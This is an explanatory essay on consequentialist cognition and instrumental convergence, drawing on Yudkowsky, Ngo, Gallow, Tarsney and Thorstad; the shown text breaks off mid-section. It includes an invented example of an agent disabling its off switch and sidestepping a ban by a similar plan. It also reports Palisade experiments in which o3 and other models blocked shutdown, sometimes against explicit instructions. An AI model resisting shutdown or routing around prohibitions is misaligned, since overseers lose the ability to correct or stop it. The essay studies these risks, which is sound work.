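# Consequentialist cognition and why planning toward outcomes brings instrumental pressures

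## What consequentialist cognition is, and what only resembles it

A system uses consequentialist cognition when it predicts where each of its options would lead and chooses one because it prefers the result it expects. A traveller, for example, usually goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford the next day, not because they like airports. The term comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and many predictions in that field depend on the concept. For instance, people who expect an advanced AI to resist being switched off usually assume that it can foresee how a shutdown would affect its goals.

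Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, set out the idea in *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The entry's exact date is uncertain, but *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (Ruby and RobertM, 2025) dates the site's writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) to around 2015 to 2017. Arbital closed in 2017, and in February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, moved Arbital's public pages there (RobertM and colleagues, 2025, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). Yudkowsky was already writing about "consequentialist reasoning" in November 2007, in the blog post *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*.

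### The definition and its parts

In Yudkowsky's formula, a consequentialist reasoner does X because it predicts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. A summary attached to the Arbital entry breaks this into four abilities: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking outcomes, searching for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputting those actions.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is that more paperclips exist. People often say that such a machine would try to make itself smarter. Yudkowsky lists what that prediction takes for granted:

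- The machine can forecast what follows from improving itself and from not doing so.
- Those forecasts come out as more paperclips eventually if it does, and fewer if it doesn't.
- It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
- It outputs whichever immediate action it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

The prediction follows only if all of these conditions hold. For example, a machine with no model of its own software can't consider self-improvement as an option, and one that expects rewriting its software to corrupt its goal has a reason not to do it.

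A ranking of outcomes is enough only while forecasts are certain. Yudkowsky adds, in an aside, that uncertain forecasts call for a utility function, which puts a number on each outcome. The reason is easy to see in a small case. Suppose the machine can have 10 paperclips for sure, or take a gamble that yields 100 with probability *p* and none otherwise. It ranks 100 above 10 and 10 above 0, but that order doesn't tell it how much better 100 is than 10, so it can't decide. With a utility function U, it can compare actions by expected utility:

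EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Each machine weights an outcome's utility by its probability. The gamble is worth taking when *p* exceeds 0.1 if U is the number of paperclips, but only when *p* exceeds about 0.32 if U is the square root of that number. Both machines rank every outcome identically, but at *p* = 0.2 the first takes the gamble and the second declines it.

An early draft of the entry called maximizing expected utility a special case of consequentialist cognition, and said that the characteristic effects of consequentialist reasoning don't depend on it. A planner with a rough ranking of outcomes and imprecise probabilities still counts as consequentialist.

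The definition also doesn't specify how the search has to run. Backward chaining starts from the wanted outcome, looks for what would bring it about, then for what would bring *that* about, and continues until it reaches something to do now. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky cites a 1970 experiment on chimpanzees. The experimenter puts food in a locked transparent box, the key to it in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes, and mixes in a second series of five that leads to no food. The chimpanzee then chooses between two keys, one for each series. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that they reason back from the food to the key. A chess program typically searches forward, from the current position through possible moves and replies, and this also counts as consequentialist cognition.

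Consequentialist cognition is easy to confuse with consequentialism in moral philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) defines as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. Yudkowsky's term makes no claim about right and wrong. A burglar who studies a guard's timetable engages in consequentialist cognition, and so does a priest who rejects the moral theory but checks the train times before visiting a parishioner.

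### Repeating what worked

Yudkowsky calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it behaves as if it picked actions for their results but forecasts nothing. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does forecast, and it plays a move because of where its search predicts the move will lead. In contrast, a program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, may not predict what happens if the paddle goes left. It may only be repeating responses that came before a win. As long as Pong stays the same, those responses keep winning, so it does little harm to say that the program moves the paddle in order to win.

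Natural selection is the largest example. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky traces how a squirrel eating a nut leads to more offspring, through digestion, stored fat, surviving the winter, mating and birth. No squirrel can represent that chain, and natural selection has no mind to represent it in. Squirrels eat nuts because ancestors with the appetite left more descendants. Selection works through consequences that actually happened, and it took "millions of years and billions of dead bodies". It can't track where this year's nut tree stands. Brains came to do that, mostly by reinforcement learning. In a follow-up post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that reward signals for things that reliably tracked reproduction, such as fatty food, operated for millions of years before human ancestors could plan.

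Planning and its imitation are hard to tell apart by watching while conditions hold steady, but they behave differently when conditions change. Yudkowsky's example is birth control. A planner whose goal was to leave descendants would have seen the problem with contraception as soon as it understood what contraception does. Human genes kept producing the same desires, because selection had fitted those desires to a world where sex led to children. Planners also make mistakes when their picture of the world is out of date, but correcting a planner's forecast corrects its next action, whereas a habit built by selection changes only after a new round of failures.

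Consequentialist reasoning also varies in how many domains it covers. The chess program reasons about consequences only on the board, whereas humans follow causes from one domain into another. In the Arbital entry's example, a person makes a good chess move to win a game and then a tournament, so that they can use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Yudkowsky calls this cross-domain consequentialism, counts it among the critical aspects of human intelligence, and argues that an AI that could learn many fields and plan across them would "start to be a consequentialist about the real world". The number of domains a process covers doesn't depend on whether it forecasts outcomes. Natural selection works across many domains without forecasting anything (the squirrel's chain runs through chemistry, weather and courtship), while the chess program forecasts a great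 deal within one.

### The cat and the chess masters

A cat hunting a mouse is harder to classify than either the chess program or the Pong player. Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the case in a September 2021 text conversation about how difficult alignment is. Ngo, an AI safety researcher with a more hopeful view than Yudkowsky, observed that the visual cortex recognises things without pursuing anything, and asked whether the cat's consequentialism therefore sits between seeing the mouse and moving the limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the whole cat is "a baby consequentialist". The cat still ends up with the mouse when its surroundings change, so something in it is finding movements that have this result.

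When asked where in a cat's brain the consequentialism is, Yudkowsky conceded that it may not be in any particular place. After a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and it uses the adjusted patterns on the next hunt. None of these patterns need involve any search when the cat uses them, but they all push towards catching mice because past hits and misses shaped them. Yudkowsky was willing to exclude the visual cortex to the extent that failed hunts don't change it, but he warned against inspecting a brain neuron by neuron, finding no consequentialism in any neuron, and concluding that the animal has none.

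By Arbital's definition, this makes the cat largely a pseudoconsequentialist, perhaps with some short-range forecasting. Yudkowsky still called it a consequentialist, if a baby one; the word had become looser by then. Ngo proposed three levels to clarify the matter: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky preferred to speak of evolution and the local rules it had built, including learning from success and searching through imagined plans. He had said a little earlier that humans have spaceships and cats do not partly because humans do more of the explicit searching.

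Very strong planners are the other awkward case. Yudkowsky claims in the Arbital entry that as a chess program becomes far better than any human, descriptions of its habits stop being informative. An observer might say that a weak program tends to push pawns or grab the centre, and predict bad moves from that. For a strong enough program, no such description ever overrides the prediction that it will make the moves that win. A reader, Eric Rogstad, was unsure, and asked under the entry about two superhuman programs, one as daring as Mikhail Tal and the other as defensive as Tigran Petrosian. He asked whether it would contradict the claim if an expert who could beat neither program could still tell them apart by their moves.

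Style might fade as programs improve, as Rogstad suggests, but it need not. Many positions contain several moves that win equally surely, and a preference for sacrifices or solid defence can settle the choice among them without reducing the chance of winning. Yudkowsky's claim rules out only a program that gives up winning chances for the sake of style. If the attacking program sacrifices a piece where a quiet move would have won more reliably, it is putting style ahead of winning and is not yet as strong as Yudkowsky supposes. Choosing by consequences narrows the options to those with good enough consequences, and often more than one is left.

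### Structure or effects

The cat example shows that the word is used in two ways. The Arbital definition is about a system's structure: it forecasts, ranks, searches and produces an output. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky kept returning to effects. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex is non-consequentialist about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky replied that this was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to a chosen result, and that "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, whatever does it. As an example with no mind involved, he suggested imagining a broken time machine that emits only outputs which will in fact be followed by more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs and forecasts nothing, but it would be at least as dangerous as an AI that aimed to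 produce more paperclips.

Ngo still thought that a system that writes plans for hypothetical situations differs from an agent pursuing goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction made sense and might make the system somewhat safer, but pointed out that the planner would become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation.

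Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, takes the effects view further by considering a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, sorted by how likely each is to work. In the dialogue, Wentworth says that most of the plans near the top involve consequentialist reasoning and acquiring resources, even before any agent has chosen one. Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument gives a false conclusion if the goal is to "win a chess game against a grandmaster", since chess programs do this without acquiring anything. Something about the task or the system must explain the difference, and Ngo could not find it in the argument.

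In the comments on the 2021 conversation, a reader distinguished "outcome pumps", which reliably bring about some outcome, from "consequentialists", which do so by considering and evaluating options. Yudkowsky asked the reader to set consequentialists aside for the moment and discuss only powerful outcome pumps, saying that one should understand work before engines. The reader thought fires and black holes would then count as outcome pumps, although nobody can direct a fire toward a different goal. The reader also suspected that physicists had instead arrived at the concept of work by thinking hard about particular engines.

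That doubt seems fair. Defining consequentialist cognition by its effects does stop people from arguing that a dangerous system is safe by renaming its parts. But the definition also includes fires, and it doesn't let us predict how a system will behave once its surroundings change, as the birth control example showed. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the same comment. When someone objects that a particular human did a certain kind of work without the predicted bad result, Yudkowsky's answer is to look at that human engine and its circumstances. Claims about a particular AI likewise require examining how it works inside.

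### What the preferences are about

Writers also disagree about what counts as an "outcome". Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, equates consequentialism with having preferences over future states, meaning preferences that depend only on how the world is once the plan is finished. Wanting only to own a trophy is such a preference, but wanting to win it without cheating is not, because that also depends on how the trophy was won. In his terms, a pure consequentialist has only preferences over future states, while an impure one also cares about other things, such as how it acts along the way. Byrnes was interested in the difference because of corrigibility, the property of accepting shutdown or correction without resisting it or trying to bring it about.

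Readers questioned whether anyone had been assuming that AI would be purely consequentialist. One commented under Byrnes's post that several technical papers on shutting down AI systems define reward or utility over whole histories of actions and observations, and suggested that preferences about future states were a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes admitted there was one paper he hadn't read, but he still took the published conversations as strong evidence that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 exchange, expected powerful AI to be purely consequentialist about the long term.

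The argument resumed in 2025, when a commenter on a later essay objected that Byrnes was using "consequentialist" more narrowly than Yudkowsky ever had. The commenter took Yudkowsky's word to refer to the need for some kind of search in solving new problems, guided by preferences that can cover entire courses of events, including the past. The commenter suggested that Byrnes call the narrower concept "farfuturepumping". Byrnes withdrew the claim about what Yudkowsky expects but kept the word, and still suspected that Yudkowsky had not fully taken the difference into account in his wider thinking.

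The Arbital entry mostly supports the commenter's usage, because it requires a preferred outcome and puts no limit on what an outcome may include. Its examples fit the other usage better, since the paperclips, the milk and the arrival in Oxford are all end states. The usages differ in whether they describe how a system chooses or what it wants. An agent can forecast everything it would do, including any promises it would break, and choose on that basis.

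The broad usage, however, allows an outcome to be an entire history, so any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of events that occurred and 0 to every other. Even a rock lying still maximizes a function like this. Byrnes and the critics agree that merely claiming a system maximizes some utility function is empty. The broad usage is informative about an AI only when combined with a claim about its structure, namely that it actually forecasts and compares outcomes, or with some limit on the goals it is likely to have.

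## How planning toward an outcome creates instrumental pressures

A paperclip maximizer and a machine built to cure cancer have different goals, but both will fail if someone switches them off too early. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), built a general thesis on observations like this one. Their thesis, now known as instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably take them. Bostrom's proposed steps include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

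The argument from planning to a step such as resisting shutdown runs as follows:

1. The system ranks plans by the outcomes it predicts.
2. Some steps raise the chance of success for many different goals.
3. The system knows this and is able to take those steps.
4. Nothing else in its ranking outweighs the gain.
5. So the system takes them.

Premise 1 is the definition of consequentialist cognition, though Arbital allows that pseudoconsequentialism, in which past selection takes the place of forecasting, can be enough. Premise 3 excludes most existing planners. A chess program, for example, plans many moves ahead but doesn't represent the computer it runs on or the possibility of being unplugged. Most of the dispute concerns premises 2 and 4.

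### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, an agent has one task and cares only about the chance of finishing it. If it keeps running, it succeeds with probability 0.80, but there is a 10% chance that someone shuts it down first and the task fails. Plan A is to carry on working, which succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Plan B is to disable its off switch first. This takes time, which lowers its chance of success by 0.02, but it removes the risk of shutdown, so B succeeds with probability 0.78. The agent picks B, although it places no value on its own survival.

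Suppose the designers now forbid B. Plan C also removes the risk, by a similar method that the rule doesn't cover, but otherwise lowers the probability of success by 0.03. It succeeds with probability 0.77, so it still beats A. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy: when one way to reach a wanted outcome is blocked, the next-best way is often a very similar one that is still open. Forbidding B doesn't change the agent's reason to remove the risk. To make the agent choose A by prohibition alone, the designers would have to forbid every plan that removes the risk but otherwise lowers the probability of success by less than 0.08.

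However, the strength of this pressure depends on *q*, the chance of shutdown. Disabling the switch gains 0.80 × *q*, minus any loss from carrying out the plan. B therefore beats A only when *q* is above 2.5%, and C beats A only when *q* is above 3.75%.

| Plan | 10% chance of shutdown | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| B: disable the switch | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
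| C: similar, costlier plan | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

If the chance of shutdown is 3%, forbidding B works, because the substitute for B lowers the chance of success more than it raises it. At 2%, the agent leaves the switch alone without any rule. The pressure also depends on how shutdown affects the goal. If a colleague would take over after a shutdown and finish the task with probability 0.70, plan A's chance of success rises to 0.79, and the agent chooses A even at the original 10% chance of shutdown. An agent would also choose A if it disliked tampering with the switch enough to give up 0.06 in probability of success to avoid it, so premise 4 is necessary.

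### Dangerous plans and dangerous planners

The agent in the example has no fear of death, and Yudkowsky argues that a planner's psychology matters less than people expect. The broken time machine from his 2021 conversation with Ngo has no desires, but if the outputs that lead to the most paperclips are ones that stop people from interfering, it will produce those outputs. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from which plans work. Earlier, when Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is safer than pursuing outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the comments in its code call the task.

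The invented example suggests that the argument depends on how demanding the selection is, as well as on which plans exist. A mechanical filter that passed only plans with at least a 75% chance of success would pass B and C and reject A, with no mind involved. A filter set at 70% would pass all three, and A might well be the plan selected.

Developers build AI by training it, which produces particular habits, rather than by sampling from all the plans that work. Ngo argued in the same conversation that agents trained to answer questions, with little contact with the physical world, would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals there, because those traits would be of little use in training. He gave the example of an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days, which might analyse the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Ngo also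 suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because doing so resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky objected that this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed.

Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He mentioned a language model that was trained with an attention window (the text it can use at once) of roughly 380 tokens, or word fragments, and turned out to work with one of about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising. He would be a little surprised by a hundredfold increase, but Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be.

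I think both points hold, since they answer different questions. Yudkowsky's is about what a sufficiently wide and demanding search would find. Ngo's is about whether training will produce such a search, which matters because an agent that never considers plan B won't choose it, however well it would work.

### When nobody knows the goal

The invented agent had a known goal, but the convergence thesis is meant to help predict agents whose goals are unknown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible world (a complete way things could turn out) gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as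 below it, and that learning one gives no information about the others. He then asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than chance if it maximizes expected utility.

Between any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one world gets that world's full score, good or bad, while an act that might produce any of several worlds gets an average, which usually lies closer to the middle. More extreme scores rank first more often, and also last more often. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of ranking first.

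Sequences of choices produce two more biases. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can get the better of two worlds. If it changes them, it gets only one world. When all three worlds' scores come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three. For the same reason, Sia tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later. If it can take one prize today or wait and pick one of four others, it waits four times out of five.

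Gallow argues that the bias toward further choices is not, in general, a reason to expect self-preservation. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. All else being equal, the bias favours roulette. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

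Critics replied that the models leave out the actions that matter. On a LessWrong page, *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen compares two plans of a million steps each. One makes a million small edits to the world, while the other improves the agent's technology first and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Gillen accepts that random desires favour neither plan over the other. But it is more useful to ask how the *best* plan is likely to begin, and in many environments almost every best plan could begin with improving technology.

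A smaller case shows how both claims can be true. Suppose better technology makes nine outcomes reachable, and doing without it leads to a tenth. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so no single plan beats another on average, but nine times out of ten the favourite requires the technology. Gallow had already said, about an earlier scenario of Gillen's, that plans which seek power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. Gillen responded by supposing a fully predictable environment in which better technology doesn't change the number of available actions, so that neither bias applies. Gillen's objection seems right to me, because equal odds between any two complete plans don't imply equal odds between first steps. But it supports Bostrom's list only where the listed steps open up more of what an agent might want,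 and in Gallow's roulette game survival doesn't do that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out when this condition holds. The model is a finite decision tree with choices, chance events and at least three possible final outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random in a weak sense: no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is excluded in advance, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

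In this model, power is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. With some idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. This doesn't conflict with Gallow's roulette game, because Tarsney compares survival with destruction when the choice affects nothing else.

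Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict, even weakly, what a random agent will choose. The proof compares a position where the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the others equally likely, with one where it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent values a perfect outcome at 1 and a worthless one at 0. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless expects 1.00 in the first position and 0.92 in the second. An agent that finds one perfect and nine worthless expects 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

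Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in the model prefers it to nearly any other position, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. The thesis is therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining that much power, and may offer little information about one with many rivals of similar strength.

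### What would help and what an agent will do

Even where a step clearly helps, an agent may not take it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because the attempt would cost more time than the wealth is worth to him. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims, each stronger than the last:

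- Goal Realization: some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad objects to premise 4. Money would help with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would care so little about the harm that seizing power looks worth it, and showing that power is useful isn't enough.

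Thorstad applies the same test to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in either of two other states, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible arrangements, so avoiding it is best in the other four.

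Thorstad raises two problems with this kind of counting. First, he describes a variant called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep forever. By the same count, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and never leave. Either the danger has this easy fix, or counting states doesn't tell us how agents will behave, because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same. Second, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't luck that he doesn't prefer the reverse. If a capable AI learned its values from reasonably good training, its good preferences might not be luck either.

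These are good objections to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. They apply less to the invented example, which fixes a goal that shutdown would frustrate. An agent counting sheep in Dreamland hasn't finished its task, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown however many states there are. Some of Thorstad's evidence about training is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but not how an agent would weigh smaller harms during a long task.

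Thorstad and Tarsney also differ on how much proof is needed. Thorstad wants a strong argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because it is a strong claim with large consequences for policy. Tarsney, who doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe, points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. But his theorems can't establish that probability, because they assume randomly chosen goals, and he doesn't claim that real training produces goals that way.

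### A shutdown experiment

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which describes an experiment close to the invented example. They gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had asked it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions included that request.

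Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a rival explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, the researchers found a misguided effort to complete what the model took to be its main task, not a wish to survive. When they rewrote the prompt to say explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, both Gemini and o3 stopped resisting.

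This counts against a drive to survive for its own sake, but an instrumental pressure needs no such drive. A model that blocks a shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is doing what plan B does, and a clear instruction may work by giving it a reason to comply that outweighs the gain. The results also fit a simpler account, in which training rewarded these models for getting past obstacles and they did so again out of habit, without comparing plans. Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain every case either. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), a later Palisade paper covering more models, reported resistance rates of up to 97% in some conditions, even with explicit instructions not to interfere. The rates shifted with the wording of the prompt, and the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing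 instructions, than when it came from the user.

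## Whether capable AI must become consequentialist

The shutdown experiments did not establish whether the models compared plans or repeated a habit. The difference matters more for stronger systems, because a system that acts from habit has no reason to block a shutdown unless training rewarded something similar. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him expect capable AI to plan. They argue that systems are useful because they plan, that strong enough selection produces planners, and that agents with inconsistent preferences undermine their own goals.

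### Hard tasks and rulebooks

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that following rules might be a fairly natural way for a mind to work. Yudkowsky replied that if so, books of regulations would work much better than they do. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A planner can look at its situation and work out what to do, but a rulebook must already contain the answer. Just 30 yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion possible situations. Yudkowsky thought people write regulations anyway because they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly toward a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and hand over the conclusions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was reading along, added that rule-followers are easier to predict, and that people accept some loss of competence in return.

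Ngo agreed about the complexity and narrowed his claim. He said an AI could plan in detail and still have something like obedience as its overall aim, and he didn't see why that should be less natural than wanting paperclips. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to train an AI to want paperclips, but they stopped for the night before he had fully explained why.

The rulebook argument rules out one alternative to planning, a table with an entry for every case. But trained networks aren't tables. They handle new situations using patterns that many situations share, and only experience can show how well those patterns work without forecasting. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, attributes nearly all the skill of current language models to imitation: a model outputs a step in a clever plan mainly because people write such steps in similar circumstances. He guesses that an untrained network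 would have a one in 10^50 chance of producing a certain difficult proof, compared with 0.1% after learning to predict text and 30% after all later training. On those guesses, text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, so people did much of the planning before the model existed. Byrnes warns that this could change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning with checkable results, which rewards success however the model achieves it.

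### What strong selection produces

Developers might also create a planner unintentionally. Arbital points out that natural selection, which cannot look ahead, optimized for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly. If the best solutions to a problem involve reasoning about consequences, a strong enough search for good solutions may produce a system that reasons this way.

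Yudkowsky told Ngo to expect training to find general methods because different tasks have a lot in common. He said it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, and that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also have more in common than they appear to. Humans can design cars, for example, without having a part of the cortex specialized for it, as they do for vision. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

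Evolution also had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small amount of DNA, a constraint that AI developers don't face. In a later conversation with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky estimated that about 7.5 megabytes of DNA specify the wiring of a brain with 100 trillion connections. He started from the 750 megabytes in the genome's 3 billion base pairs and assumed that 90% is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns neural wiring. That is too little to list what to do in every situation, so each person has to learn most things afresh. Ngo had earlier called this bottleneck a reason why humans are more "agentic" than they would otherwise be, and Yudkowsky had agreed. A neural network stores what it learns in training directly in its connections, so it has less need for a general method of working things out. Human evolution shows that selection can produce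 planners, but it is a poor guide to how often training will produce them.

Experiments on networks are more informative. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for simulating moves, so it might have learned only habits, like the Pong player in Arbital's example.

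The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own movements. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent appeared to revise them when they turned out to be blocked.

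Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes guided the agent's play by building levels with a short path and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the agent would never take, and the start of the long path as its next direction. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random alterations of similar size. Redirecting a box was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations. The plans also became readable at about the stage of training when making the agent wait five steps before moving began to help it solve more levels. This is what one would expect if the agent used the time to search.

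This is good evidence that training can produce a planner that nobody designed. (Bush and colleagues mention that Jenner and colleagues had found signs of look-ahead in a chess network in 2024 but had not investigated planning more broadly.) However, it is hard to do well at Sokoban without looking ahead, and this network runs its computation several times before each move, which suits search. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The plans they found also involve only boxes and squares, so this agent, like a chess program, can't plan to avoid shutdown.

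Systems can also be consequentialist to different degrees. Yudkowsky told Alexander that game-playing programs with a built-in tree search are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, though only about their game, while GPT-2, an early language model, was probably far less consequentialist than a human. He also suggested a test for whether a system has a goal. A blender can be good at blending apples without having one, but he would suspect it had a goal if it got itself off the counter, broke into the refrigerator and blended the apples there, and did this in several different houses.

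### Consistent preferences

The coherence argument, which is more mathematical, is that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility will lose out by its own standards. Byrnes's 2021 essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* retells a 2017 example from Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays one cent to exchange an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to exchange that for a mushroom pizza, and another to go back to pineapple. If the customer repeats the last two exchanges 500 times, they will have spent another $10 and be holding the same pizza. Someone who cared about pizza and money would want to stop, and a capable agent presumably would stop.

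Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal such a mistake, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Byrnes illustrates this with the same customer. If they don't care about pizza but love making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the same payments buy cheap entertainment. The customer is wasting money only if their preferences are about which pizza they end up with, so the argument assumes the kind of preference it is supposed to establish.

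I think that reply succeeds against anyone who uses coherence to prove that capable AI must pursue end states. A weaker claim still holds. If an AI does care about end states, it will lose something by choosing inconsistently, and training that measures those end states will tend to remove the inconsistency. Even this claim is about which choices the AI makes, not how it makes them. As long as conditions stayed the same, an AI acting on well-adapted habits could choose as consistently as one that forecasts outcomes.

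Yudkowsky complained to Ngo that people who see the problems with expected-utility agents often propose an agent without explicit utilities. He compared this to responding to a failed perpetual motion machine by designing a more complicated one. He argued that humans can find food in very different environments only because parts of them approximate consequentialism. He may be right, but this is a claim about what makes agents effective, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the rulebook argument.

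### Whether results would be all it cared about

Byrnes expects very powerful AI to have some preferences about the distant future, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them accomplished. He doubts that it will have only such preferences, and in 2025 he answered three arguments that it will.

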